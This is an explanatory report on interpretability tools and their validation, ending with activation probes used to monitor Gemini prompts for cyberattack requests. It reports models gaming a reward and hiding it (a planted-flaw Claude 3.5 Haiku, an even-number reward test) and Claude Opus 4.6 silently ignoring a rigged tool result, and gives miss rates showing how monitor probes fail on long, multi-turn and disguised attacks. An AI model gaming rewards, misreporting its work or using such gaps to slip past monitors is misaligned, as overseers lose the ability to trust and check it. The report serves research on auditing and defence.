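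A dictionary needs no labels but far more activations. Goodfire's 3 billion activations, from a single layer of Kimi K2 Thinking, took up 33 TB. Producing that many takes about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations by the formula above. Training a dictionary usually takes about three times as many operations as a forward pass through it, so training one with 131,072 features on these activations would take at most 3.4 × 10¹⁹. Most of the compute for the first dictionary therefore goes to running the model. Once the activations are on disk, each further dictionary of that size takes about a sixth as much compute as the first.

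Training a dictionary on a research model takes a modest amount of compute. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) reports that training one on 1.5 billion tokens took about 12 hours on a single H100 GPU. Evaluation took more compute than training: the study's 16 language-model dictionaries took about 84 H100-hours to train, while evaluating 244 snapshots of them took 500 to 650 H100-hours, or two to three hours per snapshot. A team that needs to know how good its dictionary is should plan for the evaluation compute as well.

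Reported GPU-hours are only a rough guide to how much compute another team would need. *Teach the Way It Thinks* (2026) reports 116 A100-hours for a dictionary on Qwen3-1.7B and 352 for one on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a slightly smaller model. Both dictionaries used the same training text and had 64 times as many features as the activation has dimensions.

#### Saving on storage

A team can store fewer activations and train on them repeatedly. *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov, 2026) fixed the total number of training activations and varied how many were different. With a total of 1.28 billion from Llama 3.1 8B, a 16,000-feature dictionary trained on 20 million different activations, 64 times each, rebuilt activations almost as well as one trained on 1.28 billion different ones. A 128,000-feature dictionary needed 160 million, so the reduction in stored activations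 fell from a factor of 64 to a factor of eight. Doubling the number of features roughly doubled the number of different activations needed.

The weakness of this method is rare features. If a feature occurs with probability $p$ and the samples are independent, the chance that it never appears among $U$ activations is

$$(1-p)^U$$

For a feature that occurs once in 10 million tokens, the chance of missing it is about 14% with 20 million activations and about one in 9 million with 160 million. Repeating the same sample cannot recover a feature that is missing from it. Koriagin and colleagues chose the sample size by average reconstruction, which would hardly change if the feature were missed, because such a rare feature contributes almost nothing to it. Using the smaller sample is a good trade-off for general research. For an audit of rare and dangerous behaviour, it would be safer to keep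 more activations than good average reconstruction requires, or to add text in which that behaviour occurs.

#### Whole suites

Covering a whole model takes many times more computation and storage. Google DeepMind (2024) reported that its first Gemma Scope suite for the open Gemma 2 models used about 15% as much computation as training Gemma 2 9B. Google DeepMind also saved about 20 pebibytes of activations to disk, nearly 700 times as much as Goodfire did. Few organisations outside the largest companies could afford to do this for each new model, though anyone can use the result once it is public.

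*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger suite for the five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. It includes transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but imitate what an MLP does to its input instead of rebuilding an activation. Each layer has 12 sparse autoencoders and eight transcoders, which vary in size and number of active features. Versions for the chat models double these totals. Four layers of each model have extra, wider dictionaries, some with about a million features.

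Dictionaries that span several layers need even more computing resources. Each feature can contribute to every later layer, so the number of parameters grows with the square of the number of layers. Going from four layers to 60 would increase it 225-fold. The number of operations would grow just as fast, but McDougall and colleagues wrote software that skips inactive features, which makes the growth roughly proportional to the number of layers. They also shortened training by starting the multi-layer dictionaries from finished single-layer ones. Even so, they trained transcoders across all layers only for the two smallest models and used dictionaries covering four layers for the larger ones. Circuit tracing works best with transcoders that span all layers, so the computing requirements limit which models outsiders can study this way.

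#### Lenses for a 70-billion-parameter model

The logit lens needs no training, but it can be inaccurate in early layers, where activations are not yet in the form that the model's final step uses. A trained lens first converts the activation with a translator, a $d \times d$ matrix, where $d$ is the width of the residual stream. For Llama 3.3 70B, $d$ is 8,192, so each translator has about 67 million parameters.

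In *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026) introduced OmniLens, which replaces the large table with the product of two thin ones, of sizes $d \times 64$ and $64 \times d$. This cuts the translator's parameters by 98.4%, to about 1.06 million. They trained 482 lenses for this model, six per layer and one at each end. The whole set has 509 million parameters, 90.5% fewer than a conventional set with only one lens per layer.

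The second saving is in memory. A lens is trained to match the model's final token probabilities, and a full comparison covers the entire vocabulary at every position. Comparing only the model's 256 most likely tokens cut peak memory on the small model GPT-2 from 16.3 GB to 4.7 GB, but made predictions slightly worse at the last layer and considerably worse in the early layers. A variant that also samples some unlikely tokens needs more memory but predicts better in the early layers.

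Training a set of thin translators on four A100 GPUs took about 20 hours (80 GPU-hours) for the 8-billion-parameter Llama and about 360 hours (1,440 GPU-hours) for the 70-billion-parameter one. A company can easily afford this once per model. The thin translators lose some accuracy. On GPT-2, the lens built from them and the full lens gave the same most likely token 89% of the time at the last layer but only 57% at the first. Pettyjohn and colleagues also ran eight training steps on a 405-billion-parameter model, enough to show that the software works at that size but far too few to produce a finished lens.

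#### Training an NLA

Training an NLA involves two language models. For Gemma 3 27B, the reinforcement learning stage took 1.5 days on 16 H100 GPUs, or 576 GPU-hours, not counting the supervised stage before it. During reinforcement learning, the share of activation variance that the two models could reconstruct rose from 0.38 to 0.71. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that this share grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each further gain of the same size requires multiplying the number of steps by roughly the same factor.

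Kimi K2 has only slightly more active parameters than Gemma 3 27B has in total, so the computation per training token would be similar. Memory would be the harder problem, because the verbaliser is a full copy of the trillion-parameter model, the second model is a copy of its earlier layers, and reinforcement learning has to update both. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that this training may be prohibitively expensive for the largest models, although Anthropic has done it for Claude Opus 4.6.

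### Upkeep when the model changes

If a developer trains a new model, its internal directions have no fixed relation to those of the old model, and the team has to rebuild its tools. Smaller updates are more common in daily operation, such as fine-tuning a model (training it further on a narrower set of data) or quantising it (storing its parameters with fewer bits). Several recent studies measure which tools still work after these updates.

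Duan retested 240 unchanged probes, each after up to 12 different updates to the underlying model, for a total of 2,520 tests. A fall in AUROC of 0.05 or more counted as a big drop. Big drops occurred in 0.8% to 3.3% of tests after quantisation, depending on the method, and in 43% to 54% after fine-tuning. Across all updates, probes for personal information had big drops in 57% of their tests, compared with 8% for refusal probes. New probes trained on the updated models recovered most of the loss, so the information was still there but its direction had changed.

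A developer can repair a stale probe without new labels by running the old and new models on the same unlabelled prompts and fitting a map from the new activations back to the old ones. This repaired all 111 stale cases that Duan tried, but the criterion was lenient. A repair counted as successful if it recovered half the lost AUROC or brought the probe back above 0.70, which is too low for most monitors.

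Other results are more encouraging. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) found that probes trained on a base model still work on models distilled from it, which are trained on another model's answers. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) tested 16 updates between publicly released models, and AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058 in its 18 main tests. The choice of layer may explain part of the difference from Duan's results. Duan counted probes at six layers, and much of the damage was concentrated in particular combinations of layer and property. Shire and Kim's main tests used only the layer selected for each probe. A developer would also pick a good layer, so Duan's percentages may overstate the damage to a well-chosen monitor.

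A monitor can stop working as intended after an update even if its AUROC stays stable. Shire and Kim set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts and kept it fixed. After the update, the false positive rate had at least doubled in 10 of the 18 tests and at least halved in another. In the worst case, it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. On a million harmless requests a day, that would raise false alarms from about 10,000 to 151,000. If an update raises every score by the same amount, the ranking and therefore the AUROC stay the same, but many more harmless prompts cross the threshold.

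The repair requires few resources. The developer keeps the harmless prompts that set the original threshold, runs them through the new model, and moves the threshold until it flags 1% of them again. In the nine tests of the study's first phase, this returned the false positive rate to its target without any new labels. Measuring how many harmful prompts the monitor now misses still requires labelled examples. Duan's repair does not replace resetting the threshold, since Shire and Kim found that mapping the activations back often left the false positive rate well away from its target. Both repairs require few enough resources to run after every update. A developer who checks only AUROC would miss most of the problems that resetting the threshold fixes.

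Many model updates also leave existing dictionaries usable. *DLM-Scope* (2026) took dictionaries trained on the base version of Dream-7B, a model that fills in masked words instead of writing from left to right, and inserted them into its instruction-tuned version. They worked almost as well as dictionaries trained on that version at five of the six layers tested, but clearly worse at the deepest layer. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) tested a published dictionary on copies of Gemma 3 1B with half the weights removed. The share of variance that the dictionary failed to reconstruct rose from 1.1% to 2.4% when a careful method chose which weights to remove, and to 7.7% when the smallest weights were removed. For Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues fine-tuned the base models' dictionaries on the chat models' activations, which was faster than training new ones and kept the features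 comparable.

A dictionary can have good average reconstruction and still miss the features that fine-tuning added, which are the ones an auditor most wants to find. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues audited a model that had learned about flaws in its own grading system from a set of invented documents. The sparse autoencoders found features for individual bad habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the idea that connected them. They cite an earlier finding that dictionaries trained without those documents do not learn clear features for that idea. A team that reuses an old dictionary on a fine-tuned model therefore saves money but may miss what the model learned in fine-tuning.

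NLAs also appear to work on other versions of the model they were trained on, though Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say they did not study this carefully. This matters most for NLAs because they cost so much to train. Anthropic usually builds its NLAs from early snapshots of a Claude model. A team could therefore start training one before the model is finished and have it ready for the release audit. A simple check is to have the NLA's second model rebuild the new version's activations from the descriptions and compare the error with the old version's. A large increase would show that the NLA no longer fits, but a small one would not rule out false details in individual descriptions.

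## How to tell whether an interpretation is true

Nobody has a list of the concepts and mechanisms that a large model uses, so analysts have to test an interpretation by its consequences. Several tests are in common use, and an interpretation can pass one and fail another. Barez and colleagues complain that researchers judge sparse autoencoders by reconstruction error, circuits by how much behaviour they recover, and steering vectors by how much behaviour changes, which makes the methods hard to compare. They add that papers often show hand-picked examples and leave out failures and simple baselines.

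### Five tests

Prediction on held-out cases is usually the easiest test to run. The analyst uses the interpretation to predict what the model will do on inputs that played no part in producing it. For a feature label, someone who has seen only the label guesses which new texts activate the feature. A label can predict this well and still be a poor guide to how the feature affects the model's output. For example, Anthropic's feature for "gender bias awareness" increased gender bias when turned up.

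To test for a causal effect, researchers change the activation and check whether the output changes as the interpretation predicts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", and their NLA described a plan to rhyme with "rabbit". They edited the description to mention a mouse, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activation. The model then rhymed with "mouse" or "house" about half the time. But when they replaced the model's activation with the one rebuilt from the edited description, the rhyme did not change. The description had a causal connection to the rhyme, but it may have left out information the model uses, which would be a failure of faithfulness.

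Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model actually computes. Researchers cannot observe this directly, so they usually measure how much of a behaviour survives when only the parts named in the explanation are working normally. Even when an explanation scores perfectly, a second analyst might find different parts. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) found 85 different circuits in one tiny network that each reproduced its behaviour perfectly.

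A finding is repeatable if it appears again when the analyst reruns the method with another random seed (the number that fixes the random choices in training) or rewords the prompts. Agreement between runs is weak evidence of faithfulness if the runs were not independent. For example, an earlier study had matched features between neighbouring layers of Google's Gemma 2 models. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, learned from Google DeepMind that the feature dictionaries used in that study had all started from the same seed, and they think the good match probably depended on it.

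An interpretability tool is useful if it does a job better than the simplest alternative, such as reading the transcript, asking the model a question or looking at single neurons. A tool can be useful even if many of its statements are false. For example, auditing agents with an NLA found a planted flaw more often than agents without one, although NLA descriptions regularly contain false details.

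### Patching and ablation step by step

Most causal tests use activation patching or ablation. Activation patching replaces some of a model's activations with values from a run on a different prompt. Ablation removes the contribution of some activations, usually by setting them to zero or to their average.

A standard example uses two prompts. Prompt A is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Prompt B is the same except that Mary gives the apple, so the model should complete it with "John". The measure $m$ is the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John". Suppose $m$ is +3 on prompt A and −3 on prompt B, and the analyst suspects that one attention head carries the relevant information.

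1. Run the model on prompt B and save the head's output at the last token.
2. Run the model on prompt A, but replace the head's output at the last token with the saved one. Every later layer computes its result from the changed value.
3. Read off $m$ and compare it with the two normal runs.

If $m$ falls from +3 to +1, the patch has produced a third of the full change:

$$\frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_A}{m_B - m_A} = \frac{1 - 3}{-3 - 3} = \frac{1}{3}$$

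Barez and colleagues warn that this ratio becomes unstable when the two normal runs give similar scores, and that it can fall below 0 or rise above 1.

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) prefer patching to ablation in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, because patching gives an attention head only values that it would have on a real input. Ablating the head by setting its output to zero may put the model in a state that never occurs in use, and the model's output may change for that reason alone.

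The same operation can test a whole circuit, meaning a set of model parts and connections that is supposed to produce a behaviour. The analyst leaves the circuit alone and patches everything outside it. Mueller and colleagues define faithfulness as

$$f = \frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{empty})}{m(\text{full}) - m(\text{empty})}$$

where "empty" means that every part has been patched. In the example, the empty circuit scores −3 and the full model +3. A circuit that scores +2.4 by itself has a faithfulness of 5.4/6, or 0.9.

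Researchers can test whether a circuit is sufficient by leaving only that circuit running, and whether it is necessary by ablating it. The two tests can give different answers. Suppose two heads both pass "Mary" forward and either one is sufficient. Ablating just one changes nothing, so neither looks necessary. Backup routes like this may explain why averaging out all three helpful heads in the Murano replication described earlier barely affected the model's preference for the right name. Barez and colleagues recommend comparing every ablation with the ablation of randomly chosen parts of the same size.

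Even if the effect is large, the head could carry information about any of three facts that change together between prompts A and B: which name is the right answer, which name appears twice, and whether the answer is the first or second name in the sentence. A third prompt, "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave an apple to", helps separate them because it keeps "Mary" as the answer and "John" as the repeated name, as in prompt A, but reverses their order. If patching from this prompt into prompt A moves $m$, the head carries information about position. The comparison prompt therefore determines much of what a patching experiment can show.

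A patch may also activate a pathway that the model does not normally use. Méloux and colleagues recount a dispute over this problem, which critics called an interpretability illusion. Defenders of the method replied that its explanations still let people predict and control the model. That defence is reasonable if the aim is control, but not if it is to find out how the model reached an answer.

### How many explanations fit one behaviour

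Méloux and colleagues measured the problem in networks small enough to search completely. Their main example is a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output, trained to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1. A network could do this in several ways, such as checking that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or checking separately whether only the first is 1 and whether only the second is 1, then combining the results.

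They first ran every possible circuit as if it were the whole network and found 85 that made no errors. For each of these, they looked for ways to read the neurons as logic gates consistent with their activations, and found 535.8 readings per circuit on average, or 45,543 in total. They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and looking for places in the network where each might be running. They found 159 placements that passed every intervention test, with at least one for each algorithm.

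As the networks' hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one interpretation, and choosing the circuit with the fewest parts did not single one out.

XOR has only four input combinations, so an explanation of it has little to account for. A language model's behaviour is far more varied, which may leave fewer explanations that fit. Networks trained on several logic gates at once had fewer explanations per gate, although the decline levelled off after four gates. But the last few layers of a larger network, trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, still contained 3,209 valid circuits. Nobody can count the circuits in a large language model, so it is unknown how far the problem of multiple valid explanations carries over.

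How much evidence an interpretation needs depends on its use. A developer who wants to predict when a model will fail can use any explanation that predicts well. But an investigator who wants to know whether a model calculated an answer or copied it has to rule out alternative explanations, and finding one faithful circuit is not enough to do that.

### Dictionaries trained with different seeds

If an SAE found the features a model uses, training it again should find them again. Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on the same layer of Pythia 160M, a small open model. They used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and changed only the starting weights.

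Each feature has one direction that detects it and another that helps rebuild the activation. For each kind of direction, Paulo and Belrose paired every feature in one dictionary with a unique partner in the other to maximize the average cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones). They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each. Only 42% of features were shared. For a dictionary of about 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, the share was 30%.

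Training more dictionaries only slowly reduced the share of features without a counterpart. With nine dictionaries, about 35% of the features in each one still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Many of these features had accurate labels, so an analyst who looked at only one dictionary would have had no reason to doubt them. Dictionaries trained with an older method were more stable than those trained with TopK, which keeps only a fixed number of the strongest features.

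Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) give a more reassuring reply in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 dictionaries on GPT-2 and found that a feature had about a 75% chance on average of reappearing in another run. This is compatible with the figure of 42%, because their dictionaries were half the size and they compared only the rebuilding directions. Most features reappeared either almost always or almost never. The unstable features, many of which responded to fragments of words, mattered much less than the stable ones to the dictionary's reconstruction and to the model's predictions, even when the researchers removed four unstable features for each stable one.

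Together, the unstable features covered much the same region of activation space in every run. Similarly, two maps can cover the same city even if one uses north and east as its axes and the other uses north-east and north-west. Gerasimov and colleagues conclude that the seed often determines how a dictionary divides a region rather than whether it finds the region.

They also tested a fix: pool the features of several dictionaries, remove near-duplicates, start a new dictionary from the features most likely to reappear, and train it briefly. The new dictionary reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary one. This method takes several training runs, but they can all use the same saved activations, which take the most compute to produce. For an audit, the weakness is again that rare features barely affect averages, even when the behaviour behind them is dangerous.

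### Random models and random dictionaries

Automated labelling let researchers score thousands of features, and they often cited high scores as evidence that dictionaries find real concepts. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) tested this evidence by scoring features from random transformers, which have no learned concepts to find.

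Researchers in one study trained dictionaries on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose parameters they had replaced with random numbers. A language model wrote a label for each of 100 features per dictionary. To test a label, the researchers marked tokens in new texts and asked a language model whether the marked tokens were the ones that activate the feature. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. In a control, every token got a new random vector each time it appeared, and scores fell to near chance. The test can therefore give a low score, but it does not distinguish a trained model from a random one.

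Labels for features from a random network can score well, probably because the network still treats the same word in the same way each time. A dictionary can then contain a feature for the word "the", with a perfectly accurate label. Features from random models responded to only one or a few tokens, while those from trained models responded to a wider range in later layers. Heap and colleagues suggest measuring this range and routinely running a random model for comparison. The gap in label scores between random and trained models was smaller in larger models, so the scores may be least informative on large models, which matter most.

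Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the dictionary rather than the model. They compared ordinary dictionaries with ones that had parts kept at random values during training. The partly random dictionaries scored 0.87 for label accuracy, against 0.90 for ordinary ones. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 when a classifier had to recognise a concept from a single feature, and 0.73 against 0.72 on a causal test that involves changing one fact about a city, such as its country, without changing the others.

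How damaging this is depends on how random the dictionary really was. The most lenient version let each direction turn by up to 37 degrees from its random start, leaving considerable room for learning. When the directions were fixed, one type of dictionary rebuilt 58% of the variance, compared with 79% for the lenient version and 85% for the ordinary one. Causal scores with fixed directions were 0.57 to 0.62, compared with roughly 0.73. However, fixed random directions could still match an ordinary dictionary at recognising a concept from one feature, because with tens of thousands of features, some will correlate with almost any concept by chance. A team that reports a good score for a new dictionary should also report the score of a random one.

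### Benchmarks

Mueller and colleagues designed the MIB benchmark to compare methods on the same tasks: naming the right person, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science. It covers four language models of up to 8 billion parameters and a model trained to contain a known circuit. Final scoring uses private test data so that researchers cannot tune their methods to the answers.

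Some methods score better only because they choose larger circuits. MIB therefore measures faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them, and calculates two scores. One is the average faithfulness across sizes, and the other is the average distance of faithfulness from 1. The distinction matters when a circuit outperforms the full model because it leaves out parts that hurt performance. If faithfulness is 1.2 at every size, the first score is 1.2, which rewards the better performance, while the second is 0.2, which penalizes the difference from the full model's behavior (0 is best).

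The benchmark's other half tests whether a method can find where a model stores a given concept and change it there. SAE features did no better on this test than ordinary neurons, which need no training. The best method learned a direction from labelled examples. This is a clear failure for SAEs, but the test covers only concepts the analyst already has in mind, and the main attraction of SAEs is that they can find concepts nobody thought to look for.

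*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports on a public competition based on MIB, in which combining several circuit-finding methods worked well, as did filtering out parts whose contribution was unstable. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a toolkit for finding and testing circuits, reports the amount of behaviour recovered, the overlap between circuits and performance in an application separately, because these measures can disagree.

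*SAEBench* (2025) introduced a standard test suite for dictionaries. It found that Matryoshka dictionaries, which nest smaller dictionaries inside larger ones, separate concepts much better, though their reconstruction is slightly worse. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* later checked the suite by scoring the same dictionary five times with different seeds. The most reliable measure, which averages over 113 classification datasets, varied by 0.2%. The least reliable varied by 16% to 39% at some settings. At one of these settings, the average score was 0.094, and a difference of less than 0.083 between two dictionaries was not meaningful.

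Another setting of that worst measure was repeatable, varying by less than 3%, but its scores fell as training went on, which wrongly suggested that untrained dictionaries were better. Across four similar dictionary designs, only seven of 34 measures could reliably tell the designs apart, and four of those seven just measured reconstruction. Researchers who choose between similar designs from one run may be choosing by luck.

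Researchers can avoid some of this uncertainty by generating data with known answers. SynthSAEBench-16k, which the audit used, produces artificial activations from 16,384 known features, some of which can be active only when a more general feature is. Korznikov and colleagues built a simpler version with 3,200 features and tested four dictionary designs on it. All four reconstructed about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features and the fourth recovered 43%. The recovered features were almost exclusively the most common ones.

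For circuits, the equivalent is InterpBench, a set of 86 small transformers built to run known programs. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) used it to show that a circuit-finding method that needs less computation was as accurate as the best existing ones. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) adapted it to test whether AI agents can work out what each part of a circuit does, using 84 circuits with 163 labelled parts. Researchers can use these benchmarks to check which answer is right, but only for networks much smaller and tidier than a commercial model.

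### What planted flaws can show

Testing a method on a model organism, a model that researchers have deliberately given a hidden flaw, comes closer to a real audit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues audited a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that had learned about 52 biases in its grading system from invented documents. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of them and to hide that it was doing so. An auditing agent succeeded if it discovered that the model knew its odd habits exploited grading errors. Agents with an NLA could do this without seeing the training data, but SAEs did not reliably help.

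Because the researchers planted the flaw, they can count how often each tool finds it and compare tools fairly. To learn how often a tool reports a flaw that isn't there, they must also audit models without a planted flaw. The planted flaw may also be unusually easy to find, especially for a tool that produces text, because this model was trained on documents that describe the flaw plainly. A flaw that arises by accident in training may not be described in any document.

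The audit also relied on earlier work on the same flaw, which had found a relevant feature in a layer just before the middle of the model. The researchers trained the NLA on that layer. Explanations from NLAs trained two-thirds of the way through the model often mentioned individual habits but not the grading system's flaws. An auditor of a new model would have no such earlier work to help choose a layer.

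Researchers can sometimes check an interpretation of an accidental flaw afterwards. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered English prompts in Russian, NLA descriptions suggested that the model took the user for a Russian speaker. Anthropic then found training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. This is strong evidence for that one interpretation, but it does not show how many other flaws the tool missed.

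### The calculator that returned 492

The audit of Claude Opus 4.6 also produced a small example of validation in practice. Automated tests had found that the model sometimes ignored the output of its tools. In one transcript, a user asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem using a code tool. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. In its instructions, the model was told that it should report results accurately and that the user could not see the tool's output. It answered 491 without mentioning the conflict.

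Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA over the transcript and looked for recurring themes in its descriptions. The themes suggested that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool and later went back to that answer. Some descriptions also mentioned deception and an incorrect result, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers took this to mean that the model noticed the mismatch, not that it had planned to deceive anyone.

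They then checked this with an attribution graph. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active while the model was still reading the problem, and a feature for numbers ending in 92 was active on the tool's output. Both influenced the final answer, but the earlier one influenced it more.

Two differently built interpretability methods therefore gave evidence that the model had calculated the answer in advance. This supports the conclusion well, but most of it can be inferred from the two numbers. The tool had returned 492 and the correct answer was 491, so the model must have got 491 from somewhere else, most obviously its own arithmetic. The methods also showed the timing and the relative strength of the two influences. The claim about deception, which matters more for safety, rests on the NLA descriptions alone.

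Further tests would be easy to design. If the explanation is right, the model should report the tool's answer when the problem is too hard to solve without the tool, and patching in activations from a problem with a different answer should change the reply. Without tests like these, the explanation is well supported for one transcript but is not a general finding about why the model ignores tools.

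### An effect that disappeared on the public interface

A result from another experiment in the same paper passed a stricter causal test but then proved fragile. A user asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, while the system prompt contained a line of code that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, whereas it always gave an odd number when the line was absent. NLA descriptions indicated that the model represented even numbers as rewarded and the request as a possible test.

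To check this, the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and converted the difference into a steering vector, averaged over five descriptions. They added it at a single token, the closing bracket of the line of code, and repeated the procedure ten times. The model gave odd numbers more often than when they added a random vector, and it always replied with a number. Unlike the edit in the rhyme experiment, this one did not contain the word it was supposed to produce, so the result is better evidence that the description captured something the model was using.

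The behaviour itself was much less stable. The share of even answers changed greatly with the size of the reward, small details of the prompt, and tiny numerical differences in how the model was run. The researchers could not reproduce the effect when they tried the same prompt through Anthropic's public interface. They describe the setting as a toy and say it may not produce robust behaviour.

The steering result may be correct in the original set-up, but it cannot support a general claim about how Claude Opus 4.6 responds to rewards. Repeating the experiment would also take some care, because the paper gives two values for the reward multiplier, one of the settings that changes the result. The printed prompt multiplies the reward by 0.2, while a note in the appendix gives the multiplier as 1.

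## Probes as monitors of live traffic

A probe on live traffic sorts requests into harmful and harmless. This is simpler than explaining why Claude answered 491, which requires an analyst to rule out other explanations. People can check the probe's answers against labelled examples without knowing how the model represents harm. The task is still hard, because real requests differ from the labelled examples and are almost all harmless.

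### From token scores to one decision

To train a probe, developers run the model on labelled prompts, save the activations, and adjust the probe's weights until its scores match the labels as closely as possible. Most probes read raw activations, although *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) reports better results with dictionary features when little computing power is available. The probe gives every token a score, so developers also need a rule for combining thousands of scores into one. The simplest rule is to average them:

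$$f_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w\cdot x_j$$

Here $x_j$ is the activation at token $j$, $w$ is the list of learned weights and $n$ is the number of tokens.

Averaging a probe's token scores fails when a short harmful request sits inside a long prompt. Suppose each harmful token scores +5, each harmless one scores −1, and the threshold is 0. Fifty harmful tokens in a 100-token prompt give an average of +2, which raises an alarm. The same fifty tokens in a 900,000-token prompt give an average of −0.9997, which does not.

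An attention probe takes a weighted average. A small network first turns each activation into a shorter vector $y_j$. The probe then learns one vector, $q$, that determines how much each token counts, and another, $v$, that determines its score:

$$f_{\text{attention}} = \frac{\sum_{j} e^{q\cdot y_j}\,(v\cdot y_j)}{\sum_{j} e^{q\cdot y_j}}$$

(Most attention probes add up several such averages, each with its own $q$ and $v$.) Suppose a harmful token gets 1,000 times the weight of a harmless one. The fifty harmful tokens then have 99.9% of the weight in the short prompt but only 5% in the long one. The long prompt scores −0.68, and the probe still raises no alarm.

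Taking the highest token score, $\max_j (v\cdot y_j)$, prevents this dilution but makes false alarms more likely as prompts get longer. If each harmless token independently has a one-in-a-million chance of an accidental high score, the chance of a false alarm is 0.1% for a 1,000-token prompt and 59% for a 900,000-token prompt.

Rolling windows are a compromise. The probe calculates the weighted average over every run of, for example, ten neighbouring tokens, and keeps the highest:

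$$f_{\text{rolling}} = \max_t \; \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} e^{q\cdot y_j}\,(v\cdot y_j)}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} e^{q\cdot y_j}}$$

Under this rule, a short harmful passage can raise an alarm wherever it appears, but a single stray token is less likely to. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie et al., 2025) introduced an unweighted version for probes on Llama-3.3-70B. All these rules can run while the model is processing text. Even the attention probe has to keep only two running sums per head, so it never has to go back over earlier tokens.

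Developers choose the threshold on validation prompts, which they keep separate from the training and test prompts. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, minimised a weighted error:

$$\tau^* = \arg\min_\tau \frac{\sum_i c_i\, e_i(\tau)}{\sum_i c_i}$$

Here $e_i(\tau)$ is the error rate on dataset $i$ at threshold $\tau$, and $c_i$ is that dataset's weight. The weight was 50 for false alarms on ordinary requests, 5 for missed attacks, and 2 for false alarms on harmless security questions that look like attacks. One extra percentage point of false alarms on ordinary requests therefore counted as much as ten points of missed attacks.

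The weights make a large difference. In an earlier version, Kramár and colleagues gave missed attacks a weight of only 1. With that weight, the design they later selected flagged 0.21% of ordinary short requests and missed 16.7% of short attacks. With the final weights, it flagged 0.7% and missed 8.6%. The threshold that flags fewer requests makes more sense if an alarm blocks the user, and the one that misses fewer attacks makes more sense if an alarm only triggers a second check.

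### The Gemini study

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind used these designs to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They chose a hard case, since defenders of computer systems ask many of the same questions as attackers. The probes used activations from a layer halfway through the model and classified only the prompts, not the replies.

The training set had about 3,200 prompts, none of them long. The researchers deliberately made the test data different. For ordinary traffic, they used coding requests from a different Google product than in training. For long attacks, they inserted harmful requests into collections of code, producing prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens. They also had Gemini 2.5 Pro disguise attacks as stories, and used another automated check to confirm that the model's response was still harmful. For each design, they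 trained 100 probes with different random seeds and kept the one with the lowest validation error.

The table gives the main results as percentages. The last row is for Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a text classifier and instructed to read and judge each prompt.

| Detector | Ordinary short prompts flagged | Harmless long prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Disguised attacks missed |
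|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 1.1 | 0.5 | 13.7 | 99.1 | 63.3 | 47.6 |
| Attention probe | 0.3 | 0.0 | 10.0 | 87.9 | 35.9 | 43.4 |
| Attention probe, maximum in use | 1.9 | 44.0 | 8.4 | 0.0 | 2.7 | 3.9 |
| Rolling windows (selected design) | 0.7 | 1.2 | 8.6 | 3.0 | 26.3 | 42.5 |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 0.6 | 1.2 | 9.4 | 1.3 | 29.3 | 35.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier | 0.3 | 0.7 | 8.6 | 6.1 | 13.5 | 20.7 |

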